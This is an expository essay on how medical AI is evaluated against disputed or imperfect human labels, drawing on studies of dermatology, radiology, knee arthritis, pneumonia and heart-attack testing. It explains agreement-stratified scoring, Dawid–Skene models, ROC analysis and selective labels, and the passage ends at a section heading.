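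The spread of the dermatologists' opinions doesn't show whether they are right. If all six had mistaken a melanoma for a mole, nearly every draw would have made "mole" the key. A wide spread is also hard to interpret, because it can come from careless doctors or from a photograph that doesn't contain the answer. Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the most disputed cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information and inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. If they are right, showing the same pictures to more dermatologists would measure the uncertainty better, but reducing it would take new information, such as a biopsy result.

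Evaluators can use methods like this only if they know which doctor said what. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with each of three dermatologists. Its public dataset had 318 suitable cases that all three had found clear enough to judge, but the researchers could use only 78 because they had to reconstruct each doctor's list from the published labels. The dermatologists were less confident and agreed less in those 78 cases than in the 240 excluded ones, which makes it harder to tell a good reader from a bad one.

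### How disputed images hide a weak model

If two doctors disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, a coin flip will match one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, examined how much such disagreement makes weak models look better than they are. They used 500 chest X-rays from Stanford for which five radiologists had each judged 12 findings, and used the majority's answer as the answer key. Three other radiologists had read the same images, and the researchers had three AI models read them too, including Google's Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

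The clearest example is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 in this table works like HealthBench's macro F1, but covers only the answer "device present".

| Panel members who agreed | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
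| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |

Gemini had a slightly higher F1 score than the radiologists on the disputed images and a far lower one on the clear images. Its apparent lead on the disputed images comes from the choice of measure. Gemini reported a device on almost all 50 of them, and a program that always reported one would have had an F1 of 0.73. The radiologists were more accurate in all three groups of images, by 5, 13 and 26 points, though their lead was smaller when the panel was divided.

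The formula for concordance with an imperfect reference explains the narrowing. If the majority of a divided panel is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, each extra point of a reader's true accuracy adds only 0.2 points to the score. A reader who is right 95% of the time would score 59%, and one who is right 75% of the time would score 55%. On 50 images, chance alone typically moves a score by about 7 points, which is too much to tell the two readers apart reliably.

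An average over all the images can hide this. For an enlarged heart, the overall F1 scores were close, at 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini. On the 162 images where the panel was unanimous, they were 0.70 and 0.35. However, the panel found an enlarged heart in only six of those images, so these two scores depend heavily on a handful of patients. Accuracy on the same images was 98% for the radiologists and 91% for Gemini, while always answering "no" would have scored 96%.

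Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 German mammograms, but this part of their evidence is much weaker. They had no outside doctor to compare with the AI, so they randomly picked one of the labels behind the answer key and treated it as the human's answer. Where the two original doctors had agreed, that answer always matched the key and scored 100%. The design of the comparison therefore guaranteed much of the human lead over the AI (97% accuracy to 56%).

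They recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, especially if the overall score is below 80%. This takes little extra work once several doctors have labelled the images, and it would have exposed Gemini's weakness with support devices. But the unanimous images tend to be the easy ones, and a model that does well on them may still be useless for the patients a doctor would want help with. Doctors can also all make the same mistake, so even a unanimous label may be wrong.

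### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote treats every reader as equally accurate, but statisticians have worked out how to estimate each reader's error rates from the readers' answers alone. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed mistakes in patients' records. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) addressed the problem of comparing new medical tests with an imperfect old one. They also noted that computer diagnosis appears to make more errors than it really does when evaluators take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

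Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the Dawid–Skene model in modern notation. Each patient has a true condition *k* that nobody observes, and a share *π*ₖ of patients have it. Each reader *j* has a table of error rates, in which *θ*ⱼₖₗ is the probability that the reader answers *l* when the truth is *k*. If reader *j* gives patient *i* the answer *y*ᵢⱼ, the probability of all the answers for that patient is

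$$\sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

For each possible true label, the formula multiplies how common that label is by the chance of each reader's answer if that label were correct, then adds the results. The best estimates of *π* and *θ* are the values that make the whole set of answers most probable.

Dawid and Skene estimate each reader's error rate and each patient's condition together. The computer starts with a rough guess at each patient's condition, such as the majority vote. It treats these guesses as true and calculates how often each reader was wrong. It then uses those error rates to revise the probabilities for each patient, giving more weight to the more accurate readers. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

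For a yes/no question, three readers are just enough to estimate each reader's sensitivity and specificity and the share of patients who are ill. Those are seven unknowns, and the eight possible patterns of answers give seven independent frequencies. Two readers give only three frequencies for five unknowns. Hui and Walter solved this by applying two tests in two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns, provided that each test's error rates are the same in both populations.

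### Three readers, with and without a shared error

A simpler version can be done by hand. Suppose each reader is equally accurate with ill and well patients, and their errors are independent. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the chances that the readers are right, and let *A*₁₂ be how often readers 1 and 2 agree. The concordance formula can then be rearranged as

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

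The same holds for the other two pairs. Combining the three equations gives the first reader's accuracy:

$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

Say that readers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patients, readers 1 and 3 on 66%, and readers 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so reader 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for reader 2 and 70% for reader 3. (The readers could also be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, which would produce exactly the same agreement. Hui and Walter rule out such solutions by assuming that the established test is better than chance.)

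These estimates change how to read a split vote. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and reader 1 calls a patient ill while the other two call the patient well. The majority vote is "well". But the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the patient is ill and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if the patient is well. The patient therefore has a 49% chance of being ill, and a doctor should not send them home based on the vote.

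All of this depends on independent errors. Now suppose reader 1 is still right 90% of the time, but reader 2 is a doctor who is right 70% of the time, and reader 3 is an AI model trained on that doctor's labels. It is also right 70% of the time. They agree on 90% of patients, because they share most of their mistakes, and each agrees with reader 1 on 66%. The formula then gives these estimates:

| Reader | Actually right | Estimated to be right |
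|---|---|---|
| 1, independent | 90% | 68% |
| 2, doctor | 70% | 95% |
| 3, AI trained on the doctor's labels | 70% | 95% |

Reader 1, the best of the three, now looks like the worst. If reader 1 says "ill" and the other two say "well", the model gives a probability of more than 99% that the patient is well. But when the other two both disagree with reader 1, reader 1 is right in 78% of cases. A majority vote would make the same wrong decisions, but it wouldn't attach a probability of 99% to them.

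The three readers' answers don't reveal the error, because the wrong estimates reproduce their agreement perfectly. Adding readers can help, since a pair that agrees unusually often starts to stand out. But if all the readers learned the same mistake at the same medical school, adding more of them won't reveal it. Difficult cases cause a milder version of the problem, because a blurred image can mislead several readers who have never met.

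Independence was questionable even in Hui and Walter's own example, because both of the tests they compared, the Mantoux and the Tine, were skin tests for tuberculosis. They combined results from 555 people in a school district, where they estimated that 3% had the disease, and 1,322 people in a sanatorium, where they estimated that 72% did. The Mantoux appeared to miss 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. The researchers who collected the sanatorium data had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found that the Mantoux missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine 3.3%. The match is reassuring about missed cases, though the 362 patients may have been among the 1,322. It doesn't test the estimates of false alarms.

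Evaluators of medical AI rarely have a lab test, such as a culture, to check against. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the Dawid–Skene model as a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful for combining labels from many people. The model is good for finding a careless reader among several independent ones, but poor for judging whether an AI has surpassed the doctors who trained it, because those doctors' errors are the most likely to be shared.

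### Grading a knee

The model also assumes that each patient has a true category, which is doubtful for early knee arthritis because the disease develops gradually. Radiologists usually grade it on a scale that two British researchers, Jonas Kellgren and John Lawrence, published in 1957. Grade 0 is a normal knee. Grade 1 means possible bony spurs and doubtful narrowing of the gap between the bones. Grade 2 requires definite spurs, grade 3 definite narrowing, and grade 4 severe narrowing with large spurs and deformed bone. Many studies count grade 2 and above as arthritis, so the diagnosis can depend on whether a reader calls a small spur "possible" or "definite".

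*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* measured how much the answer key can matter when grades are this uncertain. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students without medical training judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once alone and once with an AI model, at least four weeks apart and in random order. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study that makes its images and grades public. The researchers chose images on which the AI, trained on grades from the same source, matched the public labels 70% of the time, to give students reason both to trust and to doubt it.

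The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels. A new panel then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels or the AI's answers. The panel gave 23 of the 50 images grade 1, which counts as neither healthy nor arthritic. On the other 27, the same students' accuracy rose from 78.4% without the AI to 80.8% with it, a gain that was no longer statistically significant.

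The further analyses complicate the conclusion that correcting the labels made the benefit disappear. An odds ratio above 1 in this table means that students were more often right with the AI than without it.

| Answer key | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 clear | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Public labels | Same 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Public labels | 23 doubtful | 1.37 | <0.001 |
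| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as arthritis | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The AI's benefit on the 27 clear images was about the same with either answer key, so most of the change came from leaving out the 23 doubtful images. Judged by the public labels, seeing the AI's answer led students to change 116 answers on the doubtful images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. But if the panel is right, those images had no correct yes/no answer, and the AI mainly led students to match the public labels. The last two rows are the fairest test of new labels because they keep all 50 images, and neither shows a clear benefit.

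The loss of statistical significance is also weak evidence against the AI. Dropping nearly half the images makes any effect harder to detect, and the plausible range for the odds ratio on the clear images, 0.93 to 1.45, still includes the original 1.23. When the researchers compared each student's answers just before and just after seeing the AI's advice, they found a small gain on the clear images (p = 0.046). Because 21 of the 27 clear images showed arthritis, a student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%, so the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look.

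The panel may not have been a better reference than the public labels. It consisted of one qualified radiologist and two trainees, whose independent grades agreed only slightly (kappa 0.18 on the five grades, 0.38 on whether arthritis was present). Their grades were within one grade of each other 84% of the time, but a one-grade difference can separate a healthy knee from a doubtful one. They settled disagreements by discussion, and sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of ratings. They also graded more severely on average than the public labels, so the panel and the original graders may simply have used different thresholds.

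The researchers added to the disagreement by leaving out every X-ray with a public grade of 1, because the panel then contradicted the public label whenever it chose grade 1. The AI did not appear to copy the public labels' errors. It matched the public label on 18 of the 22 images where the panel agreed with that label (82%), but on 17 of the 28 where the panel disagreed (61%). If it had copied the errors, we would expect it to match the public labels about as often on the disputed images.

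Conclusions about the students changed with the answer key. Against the public labels, more extraverted students were less accurate, even after correction for testing several traits. Against the panel's grades, the association disappeared and the estimate changed sign. The researchers sensibly draw no conclusion about personality from this, but a hospital that wanted to select staff who work well with AI could easily make the mistake of drawing one.

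### Asking the patient instead

Both answer keys in that study came from people looking at X-rays, but patients usually see a doctor about their knee because it hurts. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) used patients' own reports of pain as the reference in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained a model to predict the reported level of pain from X-rays in the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

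Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their knees the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grades might leave out something in the knee that causes pain. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). If the overall gap were 10 points on a pain scale, it would be 9.1 points between patients with the same grade and 5.7 points between patients with the same prediction.

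Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from damage that the standard grades don't capture. This is plausible, because Kellgren and Lawrence developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations. The missed damage would also matter for treatment, because doctors use arthritis severity to decide who should be offered a knee replacement. A model trained to match the radiologists' grades would have missed the same damage, and measuring its agreement with those grades would not have revealed the problem.

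The main objection is that the model may have detected patients' race rather than damage to the knee. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can identify a patient's race from several kinds of X-ray, although doctors cannot. A model that did this could predict more pain for every Black patient, and its predictions would then account for much of the racial gap in pain without measuring anything wrong with the knee.

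In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models on knee X-rays from the same American study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Given one patient who avoided beer and one who did not, the model correctly told them apart 73% of the time (63% for beans). Drinking beer is not a plausible cause of changes in the knee that radiologists have missed, so the models must have used clues to other things that go along with diet. A model that predicts pain could do the same.

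Comparing a patient's two knees would remove much of this doubt. The patient's race, income and diet are the same for both knees, and both were probably X-rayed on the same machine, so a model that correctly predicts which knee hurts more is probably picking up something in the joint.

Reported pain is also an imperfect reference. It changes from week to week, painkillers reduce it, and two people may describe the same ache differently. A surgeon deciding who should have surgery also needs to know whose pain a new knee would relieve, and can't learn that from the X-ray grade or the patient's pain before the operation.

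## Radiologists and pneumonia: telling a different threshold from a worse eye

The panel that regraded the knee X-rays may have given more severe grades than the original graders because its threshold was lower, or because one of the two groups was worse at reading X-rays. The grades fit both explanations. For pneumonia, three economists found a way to separate the two by looking at what happened to patients whom the radiologist had cleared.

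In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied 4.66 million chest X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists. The X-rays were taken from 1999 to 2015 in the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for US military veterans.

### Comparable patients, and misses that come to light

In these emergency departments, an X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so who reads it is largely a matter of chance. Over hundreds of patients, two radiologists on similar shifts at the same hospital should see about the same share of people with pneumonia. If one diagnoses it more often, sicker patients are therefore an unlikely explanation. Chan and colleagues adjusted for the location, hour, day of the week and month, because the patients who come in on a winter night differ from those on a summer morning.

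They also needed to know who really had pneumonia, and the records show this for only some patients. Patients diagnosed with pneumonia get antibiotics, and afterward it is often impossible to tell whether they had it. But patients who go home with untreated pneumonia tend to come back. The researchers counted a miss when a patient had no diagnosis at the first visit and a doctor recorded pneumonia between 12 hours and 10 days later. They could then calculate the share of patients each radiologist diagnosed and the share each missed.

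### What a threshold can and cannot explain

Suppose that three radiologists each see 100 patients, of whom 10 have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Missed | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Share of ill patients found | Share of well patients wrongly diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 1.1% |
| B | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 6.7% |
| C | 12 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 4.4% |

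Radiologist A missed three of the 10 ill patients, so seven of A's eight diagnoses were correct. The other must have been a false alarm, a rate of 1.1% among the 90 well patients.

The last two columns are the axes of a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A radiologist who starts to diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence will find more of the ill patients but also wrongly diagnose more of the well ones, which is a move up and to the right along the curve. A radiologist with a better eye has a higher curve, finding more of the ill patients while wrongly diagnosing the same share of the well ones.

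A and C could be on the same curve. C finds one more ill patient than A but raises three more false alarms, which is what we would expect if C were as skilled as A and used a lower threshold. B finds fewer ill patients than A and raises more false alarms. Changing A's threshold could not produce B's results, so B is worse than A at telling ill patients from well ones.

This comparison works even if nobody knows how many patients are ill. If 7 in 100 were ill instead of 10, A would still find more of them than B (57% versus 43%), with fewer false alarms (4.3% versus 9.7%). When a radiologist lowers the threshold, each extra diagnosis either catches a patient who would have been missed or is a false alarm, so misses fall by between zero and one per extra diagnosis. If all radiologists had the same eye, a line plotting their miss rates against their diagnosis rates would therefore have a slope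 between −1 and 0.

### Radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more

The slope was +0.29. For every 10 more patients per 1,000 that a radiologist diagnosed with pneumonia, about three more per 1,000 went home with untreated pneumonia. A cruder calculation gave a slope of 0.08, still above the range that different thresholds alone allow.

Radiologists differed widely in both their diagnosis rates and their miss rates. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise their chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. These figures exclude the third of X-rays that doctors had probably ordered for some other reason, such as a broken rib.

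Chan and colleagues used a model to measure how much of the variation came from skill. In the model, each patient has a hidden severity, and those above a certain level have pneumonia. The radiologist sees only a blurred version of that severity and diagnoses pneumonia if what they see is above their own threshold. Skill is the correlation between what the radiologist sees and the true severity, where 1 is perfect sight and 0 is guessing. Average skill was 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th.

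If all radiologists had the same skill, the spread in their diagnosis rates would shrink by 39% and the spread in their miss rates by 78%. If they all had the same preferences, meaning they put the same weight on a miss compared with a false alarm, the spread in diagnosis rates would shrink by 29% and the spread in miss rates would hardly change. These are reductions in standard deviations, so they need not add up to 100%. Preferences matter for how often a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, but skill explains most of the differences in miss rates.

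The more skilled radiologists tended to be older and to read more chest X-rays as a share of their work. They also spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones. The rank of their medical school made little difference. An evaluator choosing expert readers for an answer key would therefore do better to ask how many chest X-rays they read than where they studied.

### Why a worse eye leads to more diagnoses

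Skill and threshold turned out to be related. The model suggests that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a radiologist should make the diagnosis whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 6.7), or 13%. The threshold that achieves this is

$$\tau^* = \frac{\bar\nu - \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right)}{\alpha}$$

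Here *α* is the radiologist's skill, *β* is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and *ν̄* is the severity at which a patient counts as having pneumonia. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With the paper's estimates of *ν̄* = 1.635, which means that 5.1% of patients are ill, and *β* = 6.7, the model gives these results for two radiologists who differ only in skill:

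| | Less skilled (*α* = 0.76) | More skilled (*α* = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Patients missed | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of ill patients found | 70% | 90% |
| Share of well patients wrongly diagnosed | 8.7% | 5.2% |

The less skilled radiologist is unsure about more patients, and since a miss is so costly, the sensible response to doubt is to diagnose. This radiologist still misses more pneumonias, because some of them don't look suspicious at all to a poor eye. (The effect can reverse. A radiologist who could see nothing on an X-ray would put every patient's chance of pneumonia at 5.1%, which is below 13%, and would diagnose nobody.)

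Lowering the first radiologist's diagnosis rate to 9.5% would leave patients slightly worse off. The radiologist would avoid about 19 false alarms per 1,000 patients but miss 3.4 more pneumonias. If one miss does as much harm as 6.7 false alarms, those extra misses do as much harm as 23 false alarms. Chan and colleagues estimate that using a single threshold for everyone would do slight harm overall, although the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Having two radiologists read each X-ray would do much more good, closing 35% of the gap between current practice and a world without errors. This is a best case, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that two radiologists at the same hospital don't make the same mistakes.

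### Do the assumptions hold?

Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Chan and colleagues had 77 facts about each patient and X-ray order, such as age, temperature and earlier illnesses. These predicted the patient's own diagnosis very well and the habits of the assigned radiologist very poorly. Still, radiologists who diagnosed more did get patients who were slightly more likely to have a missed pneumonia. The differences in those facts alone would have produced a slope of about 0.10, a third of the real one. In the 44 locations where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, this figure dropped to 0.02, and the real slope rose to 0.34. Uneven caseloads therefore probably don't explain the result.

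Detecting the misses is harder. A patient may go to a different hospital the second time, and some patients develop pneumonia only after the X-ray. By the model's estimates, about 70% of the recorded misses were patients who developed pneumonia later, which no radiologist could have seen. That makes the estimated share of ill patients each radiologist finds rather uncertain. These later cases don't explain the upward slope, because chance should spread them evenly across radiologists. The slope also stayed positive when the researchers looked only at veterans who got most of their care from the system, and when they counted misses only among patients likely to be admitted to hospital.

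The radiologist also doesn't make the diagnosis alone. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, a study based partly on interviews, one clinician described a patient they would have treated for pneumonia even if the X-ray looked clear, because the patient had so many risk factors. Another said that doctors often treat "to cover in case it is pneumonia". Some of a radiologist's misses will never show up, because the emergency doctor treated the patient anyway. A vague report might also lead to more precautionary treatment and more missed patients, even if the radiologist read the image correctly. Chan and colleagues count clear communication and effort as part of skill, so "a worse eye" is shorthand for everything that makes a radiologist's contribution less accurate.

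I would worry most about the assumption that each radiologist has one threshold for all patients, which is missing from that list only because it is easy to overlook.

A radiologist who switches between thresholds will look less skilled than an equally skilled one who doesn't. Suppose a radiologist finds 50% of ill patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones when strict, and finds 84% and wrongly flags 16% when lenient. If the radiologist is strict with half of the patients and lenient with the rest, the averages are 67% and 9%. With a single threshold in between, the same radiologist would find about 75% of ill patients while still wrongly flagging 9% of healthy ones, if impressions of ill and healthy patients each follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed.

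Random switching does harm patients, and it is fair to count it as a lack of skill. But a radiologist may diagnose frail patients on weaker evidence because a missed pneumonia is more likely to kill them. Chan and colleagues show that their model still works if severe pneumonias are more harmful to miss, but they assume that the cases more harmful to miss are also easier to see. A mild pneumonia in a frail patient may be both dangerous to miss and hard to see. However, this kind of switching would produce the upward slope only if it were much more common among radiologists who diagnose pneumonia often, and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

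*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out when researchers can show that doctors, judges or managers make systematic mistakes. This is difficult because researchers know neither what these people want nor what information they have. Different thresholds need not even reflect different values. Chan and colleagues could also explain the same thresholds by assuming that all radiologists give misses the same weight but some misjudge their own skill, with the less skilled tending to overrate themselves.

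### Comparing an AI with a radiologist

Now suppose that C in the first table is an AI that diagnoses everyone A does plus four more patients, so it agrees with A on 96 of the 100 patients. A perfect AI would also agree with A on 96, because A makes four mistakes. The two systems have the same concordance with A, but a hospital should respond to them very differently.

The perfect AI is more accurate than A. The AI with C's results may be as accurate as A but have a lower threshold. In each of its four disagreements with A, one of them is wrong about the patient, but neither is necessarily the worse reader. The hospital has to decide whether finding one more pneumonia is worth three more false alarms. It is worth it if the hospital agrees with the average veterans' radiologist, who treats a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. It might not be worth it for a disease whose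 treatment is dangerous.

An evaluator can often tell the two situations apart, because many AI systems give each patient a score and the developer chooses the cutoff for a diagnosis. The evaluator can raise the cutoff until the AI wrongly flags 1.1% of well patients, as A does. If the AI then finds 70% of the ill, it is as accurate as A at that point, and their original disagreement came from the threshold. If it finds only 60%, A is better, and if it finds 80%, the AI is better. Trying every cutoff gives the AI's whole curve.

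A radiologist who answers only yes or no gives a single point on the curve. To get a whole curve, the evaluator can ask the radiologist to rate how suspicious each image looks and treat the rating like the AI's score. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) applies this method to mammograms from a study in which 12 radiologists gave ratings on a fine scale. The area under the curve for a radiologist in the middle of the group was 0.934. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

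If several radiologists have given yes-or-no answers, the evaluator can plot each one's detection rate against their false-alarm rate and fit a curve through the points. Averaging the points instead can make an AI look better than it is. If one radiologist finds 50% of ill patients with 2% false alarms and another finds 84% with 16%, their average is 67% with 9%. An AI exactly as good as both at telling ill patients from healthy ones would find 75% with 9% false alarms, and would seem to beat them by eight percentage points.

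*Docs are ROCs* (2020) recommends fitting the curve and applies the method to CheXNet, an early AI for pneumonia whose developers described it as "radiologist-level". The area under CheXNet's curve was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for four radiologists. But the test had only about 60 cases of pneumonia, and the plausible range for the radiologists was 0.66 to 0.83, so the difference was weak evidence that the AI was better.

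Comparing the areas under two ROC curves can also mislead when the curves cross. An AI might be better than radiologists at strict thresholds and worse at lenient ones. A hospital that wants to miss almost no patients with pneumonia should then compare them at lenient thresholds, regardless of which has the larger area. Chan and colleagues' model rules out crossing curves, which makes it easier to rank radiologists by a single number but may not suit a comparison between a human and a machine.

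### The threshold of a panel

A panel also has a threshold, which depends on its voting rule. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, three radiologists looked for tuberculosis on chest scans.

| Reader | Share of ill patients found | Share of well patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years' experience | 73% | 82% |
| 15 years' experience | 69% | 74% |
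| 22 years' experience | 84% | 63% |
| Any of the three suspected tuberculosis | 91% | 53% |

The radiologist with 15 years' experience did worse on both measures than the one with eight, as B did compared with A. But only 55 patients had tuberculosis, and one radiologist missed just two more of them than the other. The most experienced radiologist found more of the ill but cleared fewer of the well, which could be mostly due to a lower threshold. Counting a patient as positive if any of the three was suspicious lowered the threshold further. When two radiologists had to agree, they found only 62% to 69% of the ill but cleared 82% to 86% of the well.

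If an evaluator used the first rule to make an answer key, an AI with an ordinary threshold would seem to miss many cases. The second rule labels fewer patients as ill, so with that key the same AI would seem to miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

An AI and a radiologist who read the same images have the same patients, so comparing them doesn't require random assignment. Chan and colleagues needed random assignment because they knew the truth for only some patients, as *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) explains. Drawing a curve still requires a trustworthy reference. If the evaluator treats other doctors' labels as the truth, errors that the AI shares with those doctors will raise its whole curve.

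### Radiologists who see the AI's answer

Telling a radiologist's threshold from their skill becomes harder once they work with an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of cases where it reported a clot and 97% of cases where it reported none.

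In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, and by the second year only 12%. The AI's core function had stayed the same, but its score for agreement with the radiologists on these scans would have risen from 70% to 88% because they had changed. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking it so carefully.

Individual radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the clots the AI reported and others almost none. A radiologist who rejects half may have a high threshold for calling a clot, may be poor at recognizing clots, or may be good at spotting the AI's mistakes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to separate skill from preferences, as Chan and colleagues did.

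Follow-up scans don't settle who was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, radiologist and AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have gone by the second scan, since a diagnosis normally leads to treatment with blood thinners. Antibiotics for pneumonia create the same problem. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan, and they were probably not typical.

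A radiologist may also do better than an AI by having better information. In an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), information about the patient's circumstances improved radiologists' performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, rather than to both.

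Measurements of which radiologists benefit from AI can be misleading, because a radiologist who has a bad day in the test without AI will look less skilled and will also seem to improve more with its help. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

The mammogram study explores dividing the work so that the AI clears the patients with the lowest scores, flags those with the highest, and leaves the rest to the radiologist. If the AI is much more accurate than the radiologist, this improves on the radiologist alone but may do no better than the AI alone. If their curves are close together, the combination can do better than either alone.

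## Heart attack tests and sinus surgery: judging by what happened to patients

The pneumonia study could count radiologists' misses because patients with untreated pneumonia tend to come back to hospital. Patients sent home from an emergency department with a blocked heart artery also tend to come back, if they survive. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used such later events to judge whether emergency doctors test the right people for a heart attack. The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022.

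A blockage in an artery that feeds the heart muscle can be fatal, but the symptoms may be only nausea or a mild squeezing in the chest, which acid reflux can also cause. No test in the emergency department can confirm a blockage, so the doctor has to send the patient for a catheterisation, or first for a stress test, which monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. If the catheterisation shows a blockage, the cardiologist usually opens it immediately with a stent, a small metal tube. These tests cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and a catheterisation can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke, so doctors can't test everyone.

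Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied the records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tests led to a stent or bypass surgery. If the doctors' choices were the answer key, a program that never recommended a test would be 97.1% accurate.

The researchers instead trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. It used up to 16,405 facts about each patient, all available on arrival. They trained it on three-quarters of the patients and examined the doctors' decisions about the other quarter.

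### Selective labels

This table divides those patients by the model's prediction, with a fifth of all the tests in each group.

| Predicted risk | Share of patients tested | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.2% | 1.1% | $1,352,466 |
| Second | 1.7% | 3.6% | $318,603 |
| Third | 4.7% | 7.0% | $192,482 |
| Fourth | 8.8% | 16.8% | $114,146 |
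| Highest | 38.3% | 42.9% | $46,017 |

Of every 100 patients in the highest group, doctors tested 38, and about 16 of those needed treatment. Among the 62 untested patients, about 26 also had a blockage if they were just like the tested patients, but none did if doctors had tested everyone who was ill. The test results can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because they exist only for patients a doctor chose to test. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

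An evaluator who scores an AI only on the tested patients learns nothing about the people doctors may have missed. Counting the untested patients as healthy doesn't solve this, because it makes the doctor's decision the answer key again.

The model's own predictions are a poor substitute for the missing test results, because doctors had information that the model lacked, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the quarter of patients held back from training, the model predicted 2,738 positive tests among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, ten times the 266 that doctors found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call the predicted number implausibly large. When they added the ECG to the model for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients.

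### Tests that found almost nothing

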